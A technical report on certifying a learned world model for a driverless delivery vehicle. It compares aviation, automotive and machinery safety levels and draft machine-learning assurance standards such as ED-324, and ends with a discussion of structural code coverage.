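The highest score on all three ratings (severity, exposure and controllability) gives ASIL D. Each step down on any one rating lowers the result by one level. Below ASIL A is QM, where ordinary quality management is enough.

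The delivery vehicle's falsely clear lane would score S3, E4 and C3 if a malfunction caused it, which gives ASIL D. The pedestrian behind the van, considered separately, might score only E2 for exposure, which gives ASIL B. Under the standard, the maker must use the worst scenario for the overall rating, so the vehicle would still be rated ASIL D. But the comparison shows how much exposure can change a scenario's rating, whereas it would not change the level in aviation.

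Van Eikema Hommes shows how far the reduction can go. A car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front, leaves a motorway on a tight bend. Its radar can't follow the bend, so it may not slow down in time to avoid hitting the car ahead. The severity is S3, but low scores for exposure and controllability bring the result down to QM, so in effect a potentially fatal hazard no longer counts as safety-critical. Van Eikema Hommes questions the evidence behind the controllability score and argues that, without valid statistics, the most conservative course is to use severity alone. The argument against this is cost, since a severity-only scale would put much of a road vehicle's software at or near the top level. For a new world model with no operating history, severity alone still seems the better starting point.

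Machinery makers use the scale in ISO 13849, which assigns performance levels from a to e to the parts of a control system that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a robot arm when somebody opens its gate. The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. For e, the highest level, the range is 10^-8 to 10^-7.

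| | Aviation | Cars | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, lowest to highest | E to A | QM, then A to D | a to e |
| Basis | Severity | Severity, exposure, controllability | Severity, exposure, possibility of avoidance |
| A single death | Second-highest severity class | Highest class | Highest class |
| What gets the level | A function, then its software and hardware | A safety goal, then the parts that meet it | A protective function |

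These differences rule out a conversion table. Two hazards at the same DAL can have different ASILs because one arises in a rarer situation, and two hazards with the same ASIL can differ in severity. The levels also require different work. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* warns that engineers derive and validate car and machinery levels differently, and that the levels are not interchangeable. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* examined the lowest and highest levels in six industries, including aviation and cars, and found only "tentative" equivalences. A maker with an ASIL D rating should therefore repeat the hazard assessment on the aviation scale instead of translating ASIL D into DAL A.

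### Harm without a malfunction

In the cruise control example, the radar works as designed, but the design can't cope with the bend. ISO 26262 limits hazards to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and Van Eikema Hommes cautioned that such a definition may miss accidents in which every component works as intended. The car industry later wrote a separate standard for these cases, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that arises because the specification is incomplete, the system's performance is too limited for a situation, or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

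A world model can often make a wrong prediction without malfunctioning. If a memory fault changes some of the weights and the model then stops tracking a pedestrian, that is a malfunction covered by ISO 26262. But if the model predicts a clear road beyond a van because its training data included few hidden pedestrians, the computer has done the calculation correctly. Replacing the computer would not help, and every vehicle with the same weights would make the same prediction from the same input. The maker may have intended the model to be accurate, but that intention is too vague to show which wrong predictions count as malfunctions.

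Under ISO 21448, the maker decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, searches for the conditions that trigger harmful behaviour, and collects evidence that harm from known and unknown scenarios is rare enough. The standard has no counterpart to the ASILs. An ASIL D rating for the vehicle's computer is therefore no evidence that the model can handle the pedestrian behind the van.

Aviation treats failures and errors together. The FAA defines a failure condition as something that either can cause, and it counts mistakes in requirements and design as errors. The hazard to the pedestrian behind the van gets level A whether the cause is a damaged chip or a gap in the data, so it can't fall between two standards. However, level A brings DO-178C's objectives for requirements, code and tests. None of these requires the maker to search for streets that the model gets wrong, but ISO 21448 does.

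## Writing requirements for behaviour that was learned from data

At level A, every line of code must be justified. To ensure this, DO-178C requires two-way links from the system requirements to the high-level requirements, which define what the software must do, then to the low-level requirements, which define how, and finally to the code.

Suppose the flaps must not extend above 200 knots. The chain might look like this:

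| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The flaps shall not extend when the airspeed is above 200 knots. |
| High-level requirement | If the pilot selects flaps while the measured airspeed is above 200 knots, the software shall hold the flaps where they are. |
| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set the extend command to 0 if the airspeed is above 200.0 or the reading is invalid. Otherwise, copy the command from the flap lever. |
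| Code | `if Airspeed > 200.0 or not Airspeed_Valid then Extend := 0; else Extend := Lever; end if;` |
| Tests | Airspeeds of 199.9, 200.0 and 200.1 knots, and an invalid reading |

Tracing code back to its requirements shows whether it does anything that nobody asked for. Suppose that, to make ground testing easier, a programmer added a line that extends the flaps at any airspeed while a maintenance switch is on. No requirement calls for that line. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that such code counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. The developer has to remove it or write a requirement for it, which others can then question.

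The low-level requirement in the table also specifies what to do with an invalid reading, which the layers above it don't cover. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developer must report it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. They might well object, because if the airspeed sensor failed during an approach, this rule would force the crew to land fast, without flaps.

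### High-level requirements for the world model

The maker of the delivery vehicle can write the requirements at the top of the chain in the usual way. A first attempt might require the world model to predict a pedestrian's position two seconds ahead to within half a metre, with other limits for cyclists and cars. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so the limit is tight enough to distinguish a person who crosses from one who waits.

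But a person at the kerb may do either, and no single predicted position can be within half a metre of both. It would be better to require the model to predict a region that contains the person's actual position at least 99 times in 100, and to limit the region's size so that the model can't meet the requirement by predicting a region that covers everything. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), ask for uncertainty to be calibrated in this way. They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, with a separate accuracy target for each. With only an overall target, a model could pass because it predicts well on open pavements, even if it predicts badly beside parked vans.

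A child hidden behind a van has no observed position from which the model can predict movement, so hidden people need a separate requirement. The maker might require the model to predict at least a minimum probability that someone will emerge from any hidden space close to the vehicle's path. Choosing that probability is difficult, but people can at least read and debate the requirement.

These requirements also constrain the design. A world model that predicts only rewards and collisions gives an assessor no positions to check, so the maker would have to add a prediction head for them. Even then, the head could output the right position while the policy used other numbers in the latent state.

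For level D software, high-level requirements and tests against them could be enough. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) goes through the level D objectives for a network whose weights stay fixed after training. It concludes that the network could meet all of them, because none concerns low-level requirements. The vehicle's world model starts at level A, where objectives for low-level requirements do apply.

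### No requirement for a weight

One way to fit the weights into the chain is to treat them as parameter data, like a configuration table. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights, which Dmitriev and colleagues judged impossible for a large network. They proposed instead to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. It can serve this purpose because it is a long series of simple calculations that a programmer can code without further information. The idea comes from DO-178C's supplement on model-based development, which lets an executable design model serve as low-level requirements.

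Under the proposal, the code traces to the network, but the network still has to trace to the high-level requirements about pedestrians. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a trained network cannot meet the traceability objectives, because training sets the weights automatically and people can't work out which weights serve which function. The maker could link every high-level requirement to the same file of weights, but it could do the same with a badly trained file, so the links wouldn't show that the network meets the requirements.

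Looking for code that traces to no requirement won't reveal unintended behaviour that a network has learned. If the network has learned that the road beyond a parked van is always clear, that rule isn't in a separate line of code. It depends on weights that may also help to predict cars and kerbs, so an engineer can't simply delete it.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) later took the same approach up to level C in *Runway Sign Classifier*, with a system that recognises airport signs from a camera on the aircraft. Of the 23 objectives they analysed beyond those for level D, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network instead of the final code. For the remaining five, they relied on the system's architecture, in which two differently designed networks run in parallel and a monitor suppresses the output when they disagree. Those five include identifying derived low-level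 requirements and tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones. The second network may limit the harm from an unintended behaviour in the first, but it doesn't reveal what that behaviour is. The monitor will also miss any mistake that both networks make.

### Randomness, statistics and missing specifications

Zietsman says the breakdown happens because "AI systems are non-deterministic". The argument starts from the aviation definition of a complete set of requirements, in which the requirements explain everything in the finished software and evidence shows that the software meets each one. Zietsman then gives several reasons why a neural network can't fit this scheme. The link between requirements and implementation is statistical, a description that comes from a study for the European regulator. There is no low-level design between the requirements and the weights. A model that samples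 its output can also respond differently to identical inputs. A maker can solve one of these problems without solving the others.

Random output is the easiest to remove. The maker of the delivery vehicle could fix the sequence of random numbers that the dynamics model uses, or choose a model that gives a single prediction. With the weights frozen and the calculations done in the same order, the same camera and radar data would then produce the same rollout every time. But that rollout could still show a clear road beyond every van. Randomness also doesn't prove that a specification is missing. For example, two radios that share a channel may each wait a random time before transmitting again, and a requirement can state exactly which distribution the waiting times must follow.

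The main difficulty with statistical behaviour is gathering enough evidence to verify it. A requirement that a predicted region contain the pedestrian 99 times in 100 is clear, but checking it takes many observations. Engineers already write such requirements for sensors, which have known error rates. A frozen, deterministic network that gets one exact scene wrong will get it wrong every time, so its behaviour is statistical only because the scenes it meets vary.

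The missing specification breaks the chain, and it is rarely an oversight. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) points out that if engineers could state the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related job. Developers use it for the delivery vehicle because nobody can write down how every street scene will unfold.

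Zietsman's own example of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, supports this reading. A neural network imitates a look-up table that gives the correct output for every input, so engineers can compare the two across the whole input space. The network therefore has a complete specification, even though nobody can say what an individual weight is for. The table can still rest on bad assumptions, such as perfect sensors, but engineers can list and challenge them. Engineers have no such table of correct outputs for driving on city streets.

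Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the documents that govern an AI system, such as the standing instructions a company writes for an AI agent. A document stays fixed even when the system's output varies, so an assessor can check whether it is complete. In a sample of 34 such documents, scored on a scale that Zietsman designed, none stated when it would stop being valid. For a world model, the nearest equivalents are the high-level requirements and the description of the ODD. It would be sensible for these to list the events that require a new review, such as a move to another city. But Zietsman accepts that complete documents cannot by themselves constrain what the running system does. The gap in low-level requirements therefore remains, and developers have proposed several ways to narrow it.

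### Requirements on the training data

Banks and Ashmore treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements, because the data largely determines what the network does. They turn DO-178C's seven checks on low-level requirements into nine checks on data. For example, a reviewer who would check whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones also asks whether there is enough data and whether it covers faults as well as normal operation.

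Banks and Ashmore's fictional example is an unmanned aircraft that must detect when it has landed on rough ground. A network uses acceleration, height and airspeed to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. They note that a very smooth landing in wet conditions could produce almost the same readings as flight. The data would then contain similar inputs with contradictory labels, and the aircraft might need another sensor. Reviewing the data can therefore expose a design flaw before anyone relies on the trained network.

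The runway sign project is an example of tracing at this level. The team wrote requirements for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and in three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image and used software to link the tags to the requirements. An engineer could then see that, of 552 images, 108 showed rain and only 48 showed snow.

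However, Dmitriev and colleagues listed the conditions separately, and their lists allow 1,296 combinations. With 552 images, at least 744 combinations must be missing, so the data could meet every written requirement without containing, say, a distant sign in San Diego fog at dusk. Some missing combinations may not matter, but the requirements don't specify which ones do. A city street has far more conditions than a runway sign, and a world model adds the vehicle's own actions to them. The delivery vehicle's data would need scenes in which a pedestrian steps out and the vehicle brakes, steers or keeps going. The maker can't safely use real people to record scenes in which the vehicle keeps going, so much of that data would have to come from a simulator, and the maker would need separate evidence that the simulator is accurate.

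Tracing upwards from the data to the requirements is even harder. If the maker starts with a huge stock of internet video, most clips will not trace to any requirement. Labelling them afterwards would help, but labels record only the features somebody thought to list. The National Academies describe a system that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Even if every picture had the correct label and served a valid requirement, the unintended rule would still have been in the data.

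The same report calls the training examples the specification of a learned component and says this specification "will always be incomplete". Designers can estimate how much more data they need for a target accuracy by plotting accuracy against the amount of data. Between the examples, however, safety depends on the network responding smoothly, so that a scene halfway between two familiar ones gets a suitable prediction. For detecting new kinds of object or conditions outside the intended ones, the National Academies found that validity depends on the training data varying in all the ways that will matter, an assumption nobody can check before deployment.

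Calling the data a specification is also risky. If the data were the final authority, a model that had learned from ordinary driving that people in the road never get hit would count as almost correct. People still have to judge both the data and the network against the high-level requirements. Requirements on data are still useful, and they are central to learning assurance, the process European regulators have drafted for trained models.

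### Properties that every prediction must satisfy

Some requirements need no examples at all, because they hold in every street. For the delivery vehicle, they might include the following:

- **Objects persist.** A pedestrian whom the model has placed in the scene must stay in later steps of the rollout, hidden or visible, unless they leave the area or get into a vehicle.
- **Actions have effects.** At 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle travels 16.7 metres in two seconds if it keeps going. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after about 7. The two rollouts must therefore put it at least, say, 8 metres apart on a dry road.
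- **Speeds stay physical.** With a limit of 12 metres per second, about the top speed of a champion sprinter, no pedestrian may move more than 1.2 metres in one step of a tenth of a second.

These requirements are much closer to those for flight software than a collection of videos would be. Each has a clear pass or fail and applies to scenes that the training data never contained. A model that predicts the same two seconds whether or not the vehicle brakes would fail the requirement on actions. Developers can measure how faithfully a model's predictions respond to actions.

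These rules also allow many predictions that are physically possible but wrong. A rollout in which the pedestrian waits at the kerb breaks none of them, even if the real pedestrian steps out. The speed limit allows a person to move 24 metres during a two-second rollout, so it excludes only absurd predictions. The persistence rule applies only to people the encoder has already detected, so it doesn't cover the child behind the van, whom the encoder never detected.

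Developers can build such properties into the training. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, use a condition called equivariance:

enc(f(x)) = g(enc(x))

Here x is an image, enc is the encoder, f is a change to the image, and g is the matching change to the latent state. If f moves an object one metre to the right, for example, g should add one metre to its position in the latent state. Peper and colleagues also describe a penalty for jerky motion. It is the sum over time of ‖p(t) − 2p(t+1) + p(t+2)‖², where p(t) is an object's position at step t. The penalty is zero for an object that moves in a straight line at constant speed and grows with acceleration.

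During training, both act as penalties balanced against other goals, so they make violations less likely on average but don't rule them out in any particular prediction. The maker would still have to check the requirement separately. The smoothness penalty could even do harm here, because it makes the model less likely to predict sharp acceleration, such as when a child suddenly runs into the road.

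### Latent states with physical meaning

Most of these properties refer to positions and speeds, which an ordinary latent state doesn't contain in readable form. Peper and colleagues want developers to build them into the latent state explicitly. For driving, they suggest dividing it into one part for the vehicle and its physical surroundings, another for interactions with other road users, and a third for everything else relevant. Training pushes the numbers assigned to a position or speed towards the true value where it is known, or keeps them within a range where only the range is known.

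If numbers in the latent state represented known physical quantities, the maker could write some of the missing low-level requirements. For example, one requirement could be that a particular number match the distance to the kerb to within ten centimetres. The maker could trace this to a high-level requirement about position and test it. If the vehicle then mispredicted a pedestrian's path, an engineer could see whether the encoder had misplaced the pedestrian or the dynamics model had miscalculated their movement.

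So far the evidence comes from two simple simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, which has four physical variables, and landing a spacecraft on the Moon, which has eight. Peper and colleagues compared their methods with a baseline model in which the first few of the 64 latent numbers already had physical meanings. Separating the physical variables from the image features reduced errors in long predictions, and training for equivariance reduced errors at every prediction length tested.

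The paper proposes generating each image in separate parts to make formal verification easier. On the pole task, this cut the number of weights in the image generator from about 200,000 to 145,000, but the average error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. The paper calls the quality comparable, which seems generous, and the lunar images got noticeably worse. A street is also much harder to describe than a scene with a fixed set of four or eight variables, because the number of road users keeps changing and nobody can label what each of them intends to do.

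Even on a street, the method would leave part of the latent state unexplained. Peper and colleagues say the part for everything else is built in the usual way for uninterpretable world models. Neural networks also tend to spread one fact over many numbers, so the policy could respond to traces of a pedestrian in the unlabelled part while the labelled position was wrong. Even a meaningful latent state doesn't explain the weights that calculate it. It is like ordinary software in which some variables have clear names but the functions that set them are unreadable. A reviewer could check the values in the cases they tested, but couldn't read the code to find out what happens in other cases.

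## Applying the machine-learning process that aviation has drafted

Aviation faces the same gap between requirements and weights. Its regulators and manufacturers are adding a separate process for trained models rather than extending DO-178C, which will still cover the code that runs them. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing this process into a standard that will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

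The process is based on learning assurance. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, covers all the planned work that shows developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and cope with disturbed inputs. Unlike DO-178C, which is used to find mistakes people make when they write requirements and code, learning assurance is used to find errors that come from the data and the training.

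### From requirements to a trained model

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V that goes down from requirements to detailed design and back up through the checks. The draft standard joins two Vs into a W. The first ends with a verified model, and the second with verified software and hardware that run it.

The process applies to a machine-learning constituent. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025, defines this as a bounded set of one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. In the delivery vehicle, the constituent would include the encoder, the dynamics model and the prediction heads. It would also include the code that prepares the camera and radar data, because a misaligned image can ruin a prediction as easily as a bad weight can.

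Engineers first derive requirements for the constituent from the system design and its safety assessment. For the vehicle, one requirement could specify a region that must contain a pedestrian's position 99 times in 100. Engineers check that the requirements are correct and complete before anyone relies on them.

**Data management** comes next. The developer sets quality requirements for the data, collects and labels it, and divides it into three sets. The training set is for adjusting the weights, the validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and the test set for the final check only. EASA's guidance also calls for records that link each version of the model to the data and the training run that produced it. The developer would need to divide the vehicle's data carefully, because two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If one goes into the training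 set and the other into the test set, the model can pass the test by memorizing. Putting all the recordings from a street in the same set would be safer.

In **model design**, the team chooses a type of network and trains it. Under EASA's guidance, the developer must qualify the training software only when claiming credit for it. The preferred approach is to rely on that software as little as possible and examine the finished model.

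**Model verification** then measures the trained model against its requirements, using the independent test data. EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much performance could drop on new inputs, and for evidence that the output stays stable under small disturbances. The committee's presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. That is true only if the thresholds cover the right scenes, and the vehicle's maker can't use the draft process to find out that it needs one for parked vans.

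### Turning the model into certified code

At this point the model exists only in a training framework, such as PyTorch or Keras, that was not designed for use in aircraft. *CoDANN II* (2021), an early study of learning assurance by Daedalean and EASA, called it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantees still hold after the model moves to the aircraft's computer. The draft standard handles the move with a document called the model description. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), by Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, a French aerospace research centre, worked out how this could be done for two helicopter functions.

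The model description lists every operation in the network, how the operations connect, and the value of every weight, but nothing about training. One entry might specify multiplying 64 inputs by a given table of weights, adding a given list of constants, and replacing any negative result with zero. A reviewer can compare the code with that entry, and a tester can calculate the correct output for any input. The description is therefore a complete specification for the inference code, the program that runs the trained network, so ordinary DO-178C works for that code.

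The flight version may still give slightly different answers from the trained model. How closely they match depends on how much detail the description contains, and Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels:

1. The description gives only the mathematics, as if computers could store any number exactly.
2. It adds the number formats. An 8-bit integer can't go above 127, for instance, so the description has to state what happens when the program adds 1 to 127.
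3. It adds the order of every calculation. Computers round as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).
4. It adds the hardware. Some processors multiply and add in a single operation, which changes the rounding again.

A match at the fourth level makes the two versions agree to the last bit. Achieving it means reverse-engineering the training framework, which is expensive and has to be repeated when the framework changes. Valot and colleagues propose a tolerance instead. If f is the truth, f1 the trained model and f2 the flight version, then for the average size of the error:

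average error of f2 ≤ average error of f1 + largest difference between f1 and f2

One of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the flight version could differ from the trained model by up to 0.017 and still meet the limit. They did the same calculation for seven other measures. The smallest difference allowed was 0.008, for R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for.

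On an embedded processor, the largest difference across 4,288 test samples was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance. In trials with less precise number formats on an ordinary server, the method detected a problem with one of two 16-bit floating-point formats. That format, which keeps fewer significant digits than the other, reached a difference of 0.02 and failed, while the other stayed within the tolerance at 0.003.

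This is good evidence that conversion can work for small networks, but not yet proof. The 0.0000007 figure is the largest difference the team observed, and they leave a sound proof of the limit to future research. None of the code generators they considered for the weight estimator supported its type of network, so the team rebuilt the network by hand in a modelling tool that generates C code. The file format they used for the description, ONNX, omits critical details of some operations, and a working group has begun drafting a stricter version for safety-related use.

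A world model would be harder to convert because each prediction in a rollout is the input for the next. If every step doubled the difference between the two versions, a difference of 0.0000007 would grow to about 0.7 over the vehicle's 20 steps. If every step increased it by a tenth, it would stay below 0.000005. The maker would have to measure the actual growth, so the tolerance should apply to whole rollouts. It should also apply to the policy's choices, since a tiny difference can reverse the order of two manoeuvres with nearly equal scores. For classification networks, Valot and colleagues add errors of increasing size to the outputs and record how much accuracy falls. The maker could use the same method to measure how often the vehicle would choose a different manoeuvre.

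Speed is another obstacle. With three candidate manoeuvres, the vehicle needs 600 single-step predictions a second. The helicopter team switched off compiler optimisation to keep the code predictable. The resulting slowdown is acceptable for a small network but probably not for one with billions of weights. A large world model would need a specialised processor, which would need its own certification evidence. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes an open design for such a processor and names DO-254, aviation's hardware counterpart to DO-178C, as a key consideration.

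### What the draft covers and when it is due

According to the August 2025 presentation, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer. Training must take place offline, so the model can't keep learning in service. The draft also goes no higher than level C, so a developer whose hazard assessment gives level A or B can't use it. SAE International and EUROCAE say these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, add that there was no agreement on guidance for levels A and B.

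The standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for its actions. The committee's study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

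### How EASA and the FAA differ

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would adapt these general rules to individual areas of aviation.

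Whether the proposal applies to a system also depends on how much the system does without people. EASA (2026) uses four levels of AI, which are separate from the design assurance levels. A level 0 system gathers and analyses information in the background, a level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human involvement in real time. NPA 2025-07 covers only levels 1 and 2.

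EASA's concept papers go further, but they are guidance, not law. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and level 3. A blog post on its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains that the burden of evidence shifts from code to the correctness, completeness and representativeness of "the training data, scenarios or knowledge base". The inclusion of scenarios matters for a policy that learns in simulation. By this reasoning, the maker of the delivery vehicle would have to show that the streets its world model generates represent real ones, and a world model that leaves out hidden pedestrians would fail.

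The same post describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can't trace an output to a rule, but can show that it occurred within the conditions the system was built for. This is a weak substitute in the vehicle's case, because the model gets a street with a parked van wrong even though such a street is well within the domain.

The FAA started with individual applications. A company with a new kind of system negotiates an issue paper, which records how the company will show compliance, and the FAA intends to draw broader guidance from these cases. It wants to begin with less critical functions and with models that don't change in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, found that it was still uncertain how to certify such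 systems with confidence.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324 because it emphasises the development process more than the finished model. The FAA would have applicants write requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data.

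The concern is reasonable because two training runs that use the same data and procedure but start from different random weights can produce models that behave differently in rare scenes. The process records would look equally good for both. But tests of the finished model are only as good as the test data, and showing that this data was kept separate from the training data requires process records. An assessor of a world model therefore needs both process records and test results.

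One of the FAA's definitions would need to change, though, because it classes a model's output inside the operational design domain as intended behaviour and its output outside that domain as unintended. If the model falsely showed a clear road beyond a van, that output would count as intended behaviour with an error in it, and an average could then hide a systematic fault.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

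The best-documented precedent is a small function, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function was only level D, which is why Collins chose it as a trial.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Being a small part of a larger system did not exempt the network from the usual assurance requirements. Cofer, one of the three authors who describe the case, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

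The precedent shows that the FAA will accept new kinds of evidence for a neural network under its existing rules. It fits what Dmitriev and colleagues found on paper, that a network with fixed weights could meet every level D objective. But it is a limited guide for the delivery vehicle. Engineers can probably check the Collins network against the algorithm it replaced, but the world model has no such reference. An agreed means of compliance is also only a plan for winning approval.

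In Europe, EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's overview of its AI work, prepared for a September 2026 conference, mentions none, but that is only weak evidence that there have been none.

### Whether the vehicle's world model is in scope

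Road-vehicle makers don't have to follow these documents, but an assessor who wants aviation's rigour can ask whether a maker would be allowed to use them in aviation.

| Limit | Where it applies | The delivery vehicle | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning in service | Draft ED-324 | The maker freezes the weights before release | Yes |
| Supervised learning only | Draft ED-324 | The world model learns from unlabelled recordings | Doubtful |
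| Nothing above level C | Draft ED-324 | The world model starts at level A | No |
| A person decides or oversees | NPA 2025-07 | Nobody is on board | No |

In the doubtful case, whether the training is supervised depends on what counts as a correct answer. A world model usually learns by self-supervision, which means it predicts what the sensors will record next and is then corrected against the actual recording. If the vehicle's model predicted only images or measured positions, the maker could fairly argue that its training is supervised learning, since a reviewer can check each answer against the recording.

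The argument is much weaker for a model that predicts latent states, because the encoder produces both the dynamics model's input and the target it has to match. No outside record shows what the latent states should be. If the encoder leaves out the child behind the van, the target leaves out the child too, and the dynamics model can still score perfectly. The maker could add labelled positions to train the prediction heads, but that would bring only part of the model clearly within the draft. If the maker trained the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, the maker would have to wait for the second issue to cover the policy.

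The maker could still use the conversion method, because it does not depend on how the network got its weights. DO-178C already has objectives for level A, so the inference code could in principle reach that level even though the model it runs could not. The rest of the draft would usefully guide data management and model verification, but following it would not show that the model is good enough for level A.

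The maker might try to lower the level. Proposed Issue 03 would allow a one-level reduction for a system that makes operations safer overall but, according to mefby, never for the most catastrophic failures. Even if the reduction applied, it would only lower level A to B, which is still too high for the draft.

The other way is to build a separate safety system that prevents the vehicle from hitting people whatever the world model predicts. That could remove the two failures rated level A, but the risk of braking for a hazard that isn't there would keep the world model at level B unless the maker could justify level C.

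## Testing the model: code coverage, prediction error and formal proof

Level A of DO-178C has the standard's strictest rule for how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. The maker of the delivery vehicle could satisfy that rule for the world model and still know almost nothing about how good its predictions are. An assessor needs other measurements, and possibly mathematical proof, to judge the predictions.

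### Tests from requirements, coverage from code

Engineers write DO-178C tests from the requirements. For the flap rule, a tester works out the correct output for each test airspeed, runs the program and compares the results. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the tests must not come from the code, because a tester who starts from the code can't notice that somebody forgot to implement a requirement, and tends to accept the code's output as correct.

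Tests written from requirements may never reach code that no requirement mentions, like the line that extended the flaps at any airspeed while a maintenance switch was on. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, which is a record of which parts of the code ran during the tests. If a part never ran, they find out why, then usually add a missing test, write a missing requirement or remove the code.

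DO-178C uses three grades of structural coverage:

- **Statement coverage** (levels A to C) means that every statement ran at least once.
- **Decision coverage** (levels A and B) means that every decision also came out both true and false.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage**, or MC/DC (level A only), means that each condition inside a decision also changed the outcome on its own.

Suppose a conventional emergency brake has to act if the vehicle is moving and either an obstacle is within stopping distance or a remote operator has commanded a stop:

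`if Moving and (Obstacle or Stop_Command) then Brake := 1; end if;`

| Test | Moving | Obstacle | Stop command | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Test 1 alone gives statement coverage because it runs the braking instruction. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage, but both would still pass if the programmer had left the stop command out of the code. MC/DC needs all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the vehicle is moving, tests 1 and 3 only in whether there is an obstacle, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether there is a stop command. The outcome changes within each pair, and test 4 would fail if the code left out the stop command.

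A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2^n. Hayhurst and colleagues report that aircraft software has contained decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. But the smaller set can miss mistakes. If the programmer had written "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both) instead of "or", all four tests above would pass, yet the vehicle would not brake when there was both an obstacle and a stop command.

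### Full coverage from one camera frame

The code that runs a typical neural network makes very few decisions. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, it replaces the sum with zero. Then it checks whether any neurons are left and moves on to the next one.

A single camera frame runs this loop many thousands of times and executes every statement. Some sums are negative and others positive, so the check on the sum's sign comes out both ways, as does the check for remaining neurons. Each decision has only one condition, so the frame also achieves MC/DC. The code that makes the predictions therefore has full coverage after one input, though code that handles bad sensor data would need its own tests.

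The maker could replace every weight with a random number and almost certainly get the same structural coverage. Whatever the model has learned about parked vans is in the weights, which structural coverage doesn't measure.

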